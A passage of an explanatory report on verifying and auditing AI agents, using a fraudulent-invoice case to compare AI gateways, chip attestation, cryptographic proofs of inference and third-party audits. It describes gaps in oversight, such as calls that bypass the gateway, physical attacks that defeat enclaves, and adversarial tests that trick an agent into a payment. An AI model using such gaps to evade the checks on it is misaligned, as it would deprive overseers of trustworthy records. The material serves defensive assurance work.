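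A cloud provider can manage agents on its own platform in more detail than agents elsewhere, as the limits in Google's and Microsoft's documentation confirm. A company that uses a cloud provider's product to manage agents on five platforms may therefore get a different level of control on each, which would be a good reason to put one independent gateway in front of them all. An independent gateway would not necessarily be more honest. Cloud providers own stakes in model developers, but independent gateways can be sold, as Portkey was.

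Cross-platform governance firms such as Credo AI and OneTrust make products that manage inventories, risk assessments and approvals across a whole company, but often rely on other software to stop an agent. Frontier advises buyers to assess a product's reach separately from its authority. One product may list every AI system in the company but control only a few, while another may reliably block a tool call without identifying the business obligation the call would breach. For the duplicate invoice, a governance product might hold the signed policy on changes to bank details while a gateway holds the payment request, and nothing will enforce the policy unless someone connects the two.

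### Calls that never reach the gateway

All these arguments assume that traffic passes through the gateway, but buying a gateway doesn't ensure that it will. Rios (2026), in *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway*, warns that linking Microsoft's gateway to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, doesn't stop someone from calling Foundry directly. The customer also has to revoke the old keys and close the direct network route. Private networking, which would help close that route, was still in preview when Microsoft made the standalone gateway generally available. Google lets administrators restrict agents to approved gateways, but they have to set this up themselves.

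Employees can bypass the gateway without meaning any harm. Someone in accounts might photograph an invoice with a personal phone and ask a chatbot on a private account whether it looks genuine. That chat would not pass through the company's gateway, and the company might have no right to it afterwards. The company can do more on work computers. Microsoft sells network controls that identify unapproved AI services and restrict which sites an agent can reach, but these don't cover an employee's own phone on a home connection.

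Programmers create a similar gap when they connect an experiment to a model with their own key and the experiment gradually becomes part of the business. Bandara and colleagues call this shadow AI and propose finding these systems by scanning the records of two monitoring services, LangSmith and Datadog. The method should find a project that its developers forgot to register, but only if the project sends its records to one of those services.

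Agents on employees' own machines are another difficulty, because a gateway can't find traffic that never reaches it. In May, Microsoft began letting some customers search Windows computers for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can act by itself, and said it would add other agents such as Claude Code. Amazon is adding a way to discover agents in a customer's cloud environment. These tools inspect devices and accounts instead of relying on a gateway.

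Purchased software leaves a larger gap. If the purchasing agent belongs to an application vendor and runs on that vendor's servers, the vendor calls the model over its own connection, so the customer's gateway never receives the prompt. The customer could ask the vendor to route its calls through that gateway, but a vendor serving thousands of companies may refuse because its prompts are part of its product.

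Payments are easier to control than prompts because the company owns its payment system. It can require every payment order to pass through its own gateway, no matter whose agent issued it. The gateway could compare the account number with the one on file and hold the payment if they differ. An investigator would still have to ask the vendor why the agent approved the invoice, but the criminal would not have been paid. For a company that rents most of its AI, a payment gateway is probably the best place to start.

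A model provider may run certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers and return one finished answer. If the agent used such a tool to look up the supplier and found a fake website listing the criminal's account number, the gateway would log the original question, the final reply, and only as much of the search as the provider chose to include.

### What a gateway cannot know about the model

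Even when a call passes through the gateway, the gateway's operator knows no more than any other customer about the software that answered. The operator has to trust the provider about which model version ran, and it can't read encrypted reasoning.

The gateway adds further doubt because it may have chosen the model. Amazon's new routing feature, also in preview, sends harder tasks to larger models in a family and simpler ones to cheaper models. A duplicate invoice looks like a simple task. If the router sent it to a cheap model that missed the changed account number, the router's choice would be partly at fault, and the application vendor might not know about that choice. A useful log would therefore include the model the application requested, the model the gateway selected and the reason for that selection.

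Gateway operators could check providers more thoroughly than most customers can. They handle large numbers of answers and could regularly send the same test questions to each provider, watching for sudden changes. For models that anyone can download, they could apply the statistical test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used on services offering Llama. Several closed models are sold both by their developers and through clouds, and a gateway with access to both could send each the same questions with the same settings. A consistent difference would show that the two services run the model differently, but not which one had changed it.

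## The case for hardware makers

A gateway's operator can't look inside the servers that run the models. The chips in those servers can take a fingerprint of the code they load and sign it with a key that neither the model provider nor the cloud provider has. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA offer this as a way to check a remote machine without trusting its operator.

### From the factory key to the release of data

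Suppose the application vendor runs the purchasing agent in a secure enclave on a rented server. Before the company sends any invoices, it wants to know which code will receive them.

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret key into the chip. Nobody is supposed to be able to read the key out, but the maker issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the firmware and of the software image it loads. This hash is the measurement, and changing a single line of code produces a different one.
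3. The company sends the machine a random number, or nonce, and asks for a report. The chip signs one containing the measurement and the nonce, so the operator can't present last month's report as today's.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the maker has not revoked the certificate, and compares the measurement with a published reference value.
5. If everything matches, the verifier releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts the invoices. An altered machine has only encrypted files.

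Attestation can prevent a breach as well as document one. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a design in which the verifier holds the keys to encrypted models and software until the check succeeds. Anthropic sketched a similar scheme with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The machine would measure every stage of its start-up, and a key server would release the keys only if the measurements matched the expected values.

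### Who checks the reports

Running a large model takes a processor and several accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can turn a whole virtual machine, a software computer running inside a physical one, into an enclave. NVIDIA's recent GPUs also have a protected mode, but Intel (2026) explains that a GPU is not a complete enclave by itself. The processor's enclave must first verify that the GPU is genuine. The two then exchange keys and encrypt the data they send each other.

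Intel and NVIDIA can each check their own chips. A customer with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs can send both sets of evidence to Intel Trust Authority, an online service. Intel verifies the processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values from a repository NVIDIA maintains. Intel then returns both results in one signed token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, the customer gets no token. Intel can check the GPU's evidence locally instead, but the local verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. A cloud provider may check AMD's processors. Google, for example, verifies its AMD-based servers against reference values it keeps itself.

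The model reaches the GPU as data, so the GPU's report doesn't identify it. To establish which model answered, software inside the processor's enclave has to hash the model's files and include the hash in its own signed report.

### Evidence without the supplier's goodwill

An enclave that hashes the model would expose substitutions that tests of a vendor's answers tend to miss, because a compressed model has a different hash and the provider can't forge the chip's signature on the report. The cloud's administrators can't alter the report or read the enclave's memory.

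The checker also learns very little, because it needs only hashes and signatures, not the invoice, the prompt or the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Under zero data retention, a company could still prove which software had handled an invoice after the vendor had deleted every copy of it.

In the invoice case, this would most help the insurer, which asked about the payment checks. If the company's rule on changed bank details was part of the measured image, a report from that day would show that the enclave had loaded it, even if an administrator later edited the gateway's log. The company must have collected the report at the time, because a chip can't now sign a report of what it was running last March. The company must also tie the report to the particular payment, for example by having the enclave sign every payment request with a key that exists only inside the enclave.

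### How Apple and Google use attestation

Apple and Google already run attested AI services for consumers. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Its aim, as stated in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, is to keep personal data from everyone except the user. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build. The user's device acts as the verifier and sends data only to servers that can attest to running published software. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) thought these enforceable promises were the most impressive part of the design.

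Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, pointed out that the system's guarantees were limited because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Apple had also designed the chips and written the software, so users had to rely on Apple for proof of its own good conduct.

A later extension partly addresses this. In 2026 Apple began moving some requests to Google's data centres, where they run on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs alongside Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, wherever a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in use and holds the attested keys in an enclave separate from the software that reads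 incoming requests. But Apple alone still decides which software its devices will accept.

Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, dates from November 2025. It runs general computing in AMD's enclaves and the models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform as comparable to a typical enclave. The user's device checks the first server, and Google's servers then check one another, using keys that Google bound to its Titan chips at the factory. Google publishes a hash of each application program before the program handles any traffic. However, Google checks the servers behind the first one internally, and the first release gave outside experts no way to inspect the evidence. Google has promised to let them inspect it in a future version.

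Both services are designed not to retain requests after processing them. That suits somebody asking about a medical letter, but a purchasing agent built this way would leave the regulator with proof that the right software had run but no record of what it did. A company would need its enclave to log each request and answer, encrypted under the company's own keys.

### Testing a model inside an enclave

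Often, a model provider won't show an auditor its weights, and the auditor won't share its test questions because the provider could train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the weights and the questions inside an enclave.

The provider and the auditor check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. This statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave compares the model's hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. If they match, it signs each answer together with the audit result. To test a purchasing agent, for example, an auditor could assemble several hundred doctored invoices and keep them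 secret, and the company could still confirm that the model it rents is the one that passed.

The prototype ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, which is actually the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's.

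Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU, because Nitro enclaves don't support them. With the same number of processor cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than an unprotected machine, though it needed a larger and more expensive server. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that include GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Memory limits also made it necessary to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. The protocol lets a provider submit the compressed version for audit and deploy the full one, which is acceptable only if the two behave alike.

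### Trusting the chip maker

Schnabl and colleagues concede that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, in their case AWS. They suggest running the audit separately on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to get a false result accepted, but it also makes the model and the test questions more likely to leak, since a single broken enclave is enough to expose them.

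NVIDIA's position is especially strong. It sells the GPUs, publishes the reference values and runs the service that checks the GPUs against those values. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, anyone using its attestation services in a paid product must first buy a commercial licence. The service also collects users' IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so NVIDIA learns who is checking which chips, though not what they process. NVIDIA says that attestation provides "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic, but the confirmation still depends on NVIDIA, even though it may be independent of the cloud provider.

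This conflict is milder than the application vendor's. NVIDIA gains nothing from a finding that the duplicate invoice was somebody else's fault. But it wants to protect the reputation of its enclaves, so it might be slow to admit a defect that cast doubt on every report its chips had signed. Customers would have trouble finding such a defect themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank attested records highest in their scheme for grading evidence, but they list a compromise of the maker's root of trust as undetectable even at that grade.

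Physical access is a more immediate problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat an enclave's protection. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* names Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's enclaves as the three that whole industries rely on.

The makers replied that they had never promised to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 GPU, as noze quotes it, also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 fixes for a different flaw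 that also required physical access and fell outside AMD's stated protections.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the feared attacker is a remote hacker. But many customers want an enclave to protect them from the cloud operator, which has physical access to the servers. Attestation still guards against an administrator who works through software, but customers depend on the operator's locks, guards and staff vetting to stop someone who can reach the hardware. Google acknowledges this dependence by listing the physical security of its data centres among the defences of Private AI Compute.

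### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the chip maker from the chain of trust. The model provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then supplies a proof that the committed model produces a certain answer to a certain prompt. A customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights.

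To make the proof, the provider expresses the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Much of that calculation is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck tests such sums. Checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so about a million terms take 20. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the prover answers with a short polynomial, and the remaining problem halves in size. A prover that started with a false total has almost no chance of staying consistent to the end. The verifier does little work, but the prover must work through all the terms. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

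The resources needed for proving have fallen quickly. The table gives figures reported by developers, who used different hardware and security settings. Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
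| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | About 18.8 MB |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the clearest account of current costs. Making a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove at public GPU prices. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A company could easily afford that for a disputed payment, and perhaps for every large payment.

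Sable has drawbacks that its price doesn't reflect. The provider has to serve a special whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how the server groups its work. That version's top choice for the next token matched the ordinary model's at only 86.3% of positions. The proofs also leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

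Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and works on a much larger model. According to Solberg, each proof checks a single output token by default, and a reply that the provider cut short would still pass. An account number spans several tokens, so a company would want the optional mode, which checks every token of a stored reply but by a looser standard.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that is faster than a full cryptographic proof but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to a complete record of the model's calculation, then reveals the values along randomly chosen paths through it. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds. One check might miss a substituted model, but a provider that cheated regularly would probably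 fail a check eventually, so the method is more useful to a company that processes thousands of invoices than to an investigator who has to explain a single invoice.

For now, enclaves are the practical choice for checking every request, but many companies have neither enclaves nor proofs. noze observes that logs are still the evidence available in production, and that Amazon Bedrock doesn't log model calls until the customer turns logging on.

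### Genuine software, wrong payment

Even a flawless proof usually covers only the model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove only a single model run, so a provider could invent the results of tools it hosts. If a supplier lookup returned the criminal's account number, the proof would show that the model had processed the false number correctly.

An enclave has the same weakness. It would accept the doctored invoice, hash it accurately and sign a truthful record of having read it. The attestation report also doesn't compare the agent's decision with the purchase order, or with what a careful accountant would have done. A model can run exactly as its developer published it and still approve the payment.

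A measurement also identifies code without showing whether the code is good. An enclave would load a payment rule with a gap in it just as a gateway would, and its reports would still match the reference value. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit backed by strong evidence produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

Someone therefore has to read the code behind the hash and judge whether it does what the company promised. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own attestation service, but still brought in an outside security firm, NCC Group, to examine Private AI Compute.

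## The case for independent auditors

The argument for hiring an independent auditor is that an opinion is worth something to outsiders only if the signer gains nothing from a favourable result. If Google's own engineers had reviewed the code behind Private AI Compute and declared it sound, customers would have had reason to discount their verdict, because Google sells the service.

Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer in the invoice case thinks there is a 70% chance that the payment checks were running that day. If the application vendor would say they were running whether or not it was true, its statement leaves the insurer's estimate at 70%. Now suppose an auditor would confirm working checks 95% of the time and mistakenly confirm missing ones 20% of the time. A favourable opinion from that auditor raises the estimate to about 92%. An auditor who profited from saying yes, or an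 honest one who didn't know what to look for, would confirm missing checks more often.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. It argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. According to the paper, publishing more information would not fix this, because many of the important details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read them in private and publish a conclusion. Several contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The paper asks for safeguards against auditors' conflicts of interest, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

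The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But an independent auditor can still run a poor test because, as the paper points out, tests of AI systems often fail to measure what assessors intend, and nobody can easily predict how customers will use a system.

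Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, suggests that a buyer can check whether the evaluator helped design the controls it is reviewing, what it left out of scope, whether it had enough evidence, and whether it was free to publish unfavorable findings. Desai runs Schellman, which sells these audits, and some of her other recommendations, such as minimum qualifications and independent quality review, would suit established firms like hers. These are still sensible questions, and a buyer can ask Schellman the same ones.

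The companies that use AI have the clearest need for an auditor. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* quotes Dave Garland, a property technology investor, who complains that established industries must accept full liability for systems they neither control nor fully audit. AI developers rarely let customers check their software, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An application vendor with a thousand customers could hardly let each one send an inspection team, but it can admit one auditor and give every customer the report.

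### An audit of the purchasing agent

The vendor of the purchasing agent could hire an audit firm. An audit under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

The two sides first agree on the scope, which should name the agent, its tools, the model versions and the data it handles. Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that vague wording such as "the agent" often means the audit didn't cover what a customer actually uses. If the scope included reading invoices but left out the payment tool, the vendor could earn a favourable opinion even if the agent sent payments to criminals.

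The auditor then needs specific criteria, because nobody can test whether an agent is simply trustworthy. One criterion could be that the agent holds every payment to a changed bank account until an employee has confirmed the change. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that a benchmark only produces a score, while a real evaluation starts by defining what "good" means in context. Published standards supply general criteria, and the vendor usually writes the specific controls meant to satisfy them, so a customer has to check that those controls address its own concerns. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures instead of accepting the client's.

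Auditors then review evidence such as policies, settings, logs, contracts and interviews with staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also directs them to the licence terms of the underlying models and to certifications such as SOC 2. Some of this evidence is weak. According to myctrl.tools, a website that reproduces the AIUC-1 requirements, auditors typically accept a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or a few example log entries, as proof that a company logs its AI system's activity. A screenshot can show that logging was on when someone took it, but the regulator wants to know whether logging was running on the day of the payment.

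The auditor has to test both the controls and the agent. For the controls, the auditor might pick payments from the past year, ask for the approval behind each one, and find out who could have switched off the bank-details rule. A fixed rule behaves the same way every time, so the auditor can test it once and concentrate on who could have changed it.

A language model might approve an invoice that it rejected an hour earlier. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told Fathom that traditional assurance suits products that always give the same output for the same input. An auditor would have to send the purchasing agent many doctored invoices to learn much about it. If the agent caught all of 300 randomly chosen fakes, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of fakes of that sort. The insurer would still learn little about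 how the agent handles kinds of fakes that the auditor hadn't thought of.

The auditor then writes an opinion. In a SOC 2 report, an unqualified opinion is favourable, a qualified one makes an exception for a particular problem, and an adverse one is unfavourable. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. Customers should read past the first page, because an auditor may give an unqualified opinion and still list tests that the vendor failed.

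Follow-up depends partly on whether the vendor accepts the findings. Desai describes a developer that disputes a serious security flaw or presses the evaluator to narrow the scope, and she argues that the evaluator must be able to stand by its evidence. After the vendor fixes a fault, the auditor should repeat the failed test and check that the fix hasn't caused new faults. For example, if the vendor changes the agent's prompt to catch altered account numbers, the agent may stop catching repeat invoices.

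### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 test

A supplier may present any of these as proof that somebody has audited its AI. They cover different things.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A service firm's controls over a system | How an organisation manages its AI | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who writes the criteria | The AICPA, the US accountants' institute | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) |
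| Who approves the auditors | State licensing boards, with peer review by the profession | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| What the customer sees | An accountant's opinion and a description of the system; a Type 2 report adds test results | A certificate | A certificate and an auditor's report |
| How often | Usually once a year | A three-year certificate with yearly checks | A yearly audit with quarterly technical retests |
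| What it might add in the invoice case | Whether the vendor controlled changes to its payment rule | Whether the vendor assessed the risk of letting an agent approve payments | Whether testers could trick the agent into a payment |

SOC 2 has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a vendor can leave out processing integrity, which covers whether a system handles transactions completely and accurately and is the most relevant category to a duplicate invoice. A buyer should also check the type of report. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period. The insurer needs a Type 2 report for a period that includes the day of the payment.

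ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check whether a company has policies for AI, has made people responsible for them and reviews its risks. A well-run company can still build an agent that misses a changed account number, so the certificate is weak evidence about any one product. Its advantage is that accreditation bodies check the certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a companion standard for certifiers, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifying management systems. An accreditation body can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent and impartial. The certifier BSI, for instance, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by American, Dutch and British bodies, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

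AIUC-1 is the only one of these standards designed for agents. AIUC launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Schellman reports that AIUC does the technical testing itself, using thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents. An accredited audit firm examines the rest of the evidence and writes a report. AIUC then issues the certificate, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*.

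According to Zeltser's review, AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what to submit. Vendors can also meet some of the requirements on safety and social harm with documents alone, without any test of the agent. Zeltser adds that AIUC accredits the auditors and sells insurance for the agents it certifies, so the standard rests largely on AIUC's own authority.

Even so, companies have begun to use it. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG staff to collect their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it did not remove the risks. BlackLine's certificate is closer to the invoice case. In November 2026 the company, which sells software to finance departments, said its platform was the first of its kind to obtain one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves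 AIUC-1 Certification*). A finance director considering BlackLine would still need to ask which agent AIUC tested and whether that agent could approve payments during the tests.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC began offering a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports their claim that this is the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The combination fills a gap, since an accountant could check that nobody had changed a purchasing agent's rules without approval, and AIUC could try to fool the agent with a false invoice. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

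SOC 2 does not yet have criteria written for AI. Auditors still use criteria from 2017 with guidance revised in 2022, according to ControlForge's *SOC 2* (2026). The AICPA published a draft replacement in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the draft's new AI topics, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned training data and automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt it sooner.

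The AI topics in the draft are points of focus, which a SOC 2 auditor considers when judging whether a company meets a criterion. The company does not have to satisfy each one separately, so a vendor could pass under the new criteria without a specific test for prompt manipulation if its auditor thought other controls were enough. In November, the AICPA also proposed changes to how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A customer would look in that description for the name of the model and its supplier.

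Auditors can already consider AI in SOC examinations. KPMG tells them to determine when a client's use of AI matters to the examination and how it affects the risks and controls they examine. But until the AICPA adopts new criteria, two competent firms might reach different conclusions about the same AI purchasing agent.

### Suppliers outside the audit

An application vendor's SOC 2 report often covers only the vendor's own systems. The AICPA's rules give the vendor two ways to handle an important supplier. With the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's relevant controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation. With the carve-out method, the report names the supplier's service and lists the controls that the vendor assumes the supplier has, but the auditor doesn't test them. The auditor does check how the vendor monitors the supplier, which the vendor might do by reading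 the supplier's own SOC 2 report each year.

Carving suppliers out is reasonable because a model provider with thousands of business customers can't let every customer's auditor inspect its servers. If every supplier had a report and used the carve-out, the result for the purchasing agent might look like this.

| Whose report | What the auditor might test | What the report might leave out |
|---|---|---|
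| Application vendor | Who can change the agent's prompt and payment rules | The gateway, the model provider and the cloud |
| Gateway | Who can change its filters, and how it protects its logs | Its own cloud and the models it connects to |
| Model provider | Access to its systems and the release of new versions | The cloud it rents |
| Cloud | Data-centre security and administrators' access | The models and applications its customers build |

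The chips would have no row, because a SOC 2 report covers a service. Every report in the table could be favourable even if no auditor had followed an invoice from the prompt to the payment. Garland told Fathom that vendors often present the underlying model's reputation as their own, and compared this to calling a car safe because of its engine when the steering is faulty. A carve-out can encourage the same mistake, since a customer may see a well-known model provider's SOC 2 report and assume that it covers the application.

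The reports may also cover different periods. If the application vendor's report runs from January to December and the model provider's from October to September, the provider's latest report won't cover a payment made in November. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a letter in which their managers state that nothing important has changed, but no auditor checks it.

Carve-outs are useful in one way, because they require vendors to write down what they expect of others. A SOC 2 report also lists the controls that customers must operate themselves. If the application vendor expected the company's payment system to reject repeat invoices, that should be on the list. Someone at the company who read the list could then notice that the payment system did not reject them and fix it before the criminal's invoice arrived. The report may therefore prevent a loss even if the audit took place too early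 or too late to catch the payment itself.

The Security Boulevard essay calls for reports from every supplier, which would fill in more of the table. It also distinguishes the company deploying AI from the developers and integrators who build its workflows, because these builders make important decisions quickly, often without a security review. In the invoice case, such a team might have connected the agent to the payment system. Even if the company's policies were excellent and its suppliers' reports favourable, the fault could lie in a few lines of that team's code.

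### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord under which AI developers agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether those controls work. The accord also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the findings. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary, and the deadline applies only to hiring an auditor, so the first audit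 opinions will come later.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The deadlines add to the difficulty because, according to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have chosen their auditors.

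Virginia and Connecticut are considering a way to decide who qualifies. Their bills would create independent verification organisations, expert bodies separate from the industry that test AI systems against outcomes set by the government. Fathom reports that the bills have advanced in both states. In the usual version of this idea, the government licenses the verifiers and can withdraw a licence. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

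Illinois's audit requirement and the accord bind frontier developers, so neither requires the company in the invoice case, or its application vendor, to commission an audit of the purchasing agent. An audit of the model provider's safety controls is unlikely to examine how one customer checks bank details. If the company is large and listed in the United States, its financial auditors may already test its controls over payments, but they look for errors big enough to mislead investors, and a single false invoice is seldom that large.

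Most deploying companies therefore get only the assurance they ask for in a contract. Such requests can work. No regulator requires SOC 2, but ControlForge reports that software firms can hardly sell to large American companies without it. A company buying a purchasing agent could ask for a Type 2 report that includes processing integrity, a test of the agent with its payment tool connected, and the latest quarterly results. A small business would have less influence and might have to accept whatever report the vendor already has.

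Outside audits cost too much to use everywhere. Nadkarni told Fathom that hiring external auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that they become almost standard for high-risk decisions. An agent that can send money to a new bank account is a good candidate for an outside audit, while one that drafts replies to suppliers may not be. Desai says an expensive process would also shut out smaller vendors.

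If a vendor says its system is safe, Garland would also ask whether the vendor will bear the loss if the system fails. The vendor may have good reasons to refuse, since it can't control how customers use the agent. But its answer helps the company decide how much insurance to buy and how far to rely on the audit report.

### Auditing all year round

Critics often complain that audits come late and examine only a few transactions. If the agent pays 10,000 invoices a year and the auditor examines 25 at random, the chance that the false invoice is among them is 1 in 400. Even if the auditor found it, the report would probably reach the insurer months after the money had gone.

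Sampling is better at catching faults that last. If an administrator had switched off the bank-details rule for all of March, about a twelfth of the year's payments would have gone out without the check. A random sample of 25 payments would include at least one of these about 89% of the time, and that payment's record should show that the check was missing.

AI systems also change more often than auditors review them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts its model or the surrounding software. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. An opinion on the purchasing agent might lapse if the vendor switched models, gave the agent a new tool or edited the payment rule. A customer would then know that the opinion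 was out of date, which it couldn't learn from a static report.

They would also match the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, in detail. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings and the model's behaviour. AIUC's quarterly retests are a modest step in this direction, but an agent could still run for nearly three months after a change before its next test.

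With continuous auditing, the auditor's software could compare the account number on each of the 10,000 payments with the one on file. It would report the false invoice within minutes, perhaps soon enough for the bank to recover the money. But it would catch only the kinds of error it was programmed to look for. A repeat invoice with the original bank details would pass unless the software also searched for duplicates.

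An auditor can stay independent by sending an alert about a payment and leaving the company's gateway to hold it. If the auditor's own software stopped the payment, the auditor would be running one of the company's controls and would have to judge its own work in the next report.

Continuous auditing doesn't prevent false records. The auditor's software reads what the company and its suppliers send, so if an administrator can delete an entry before it is sent, the auditor will receive an incomplete record. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the client. They place the best current practice at the first level and say that the top two are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor who wants to rely on a live feed needs a log that the client can't alter without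 being detected.

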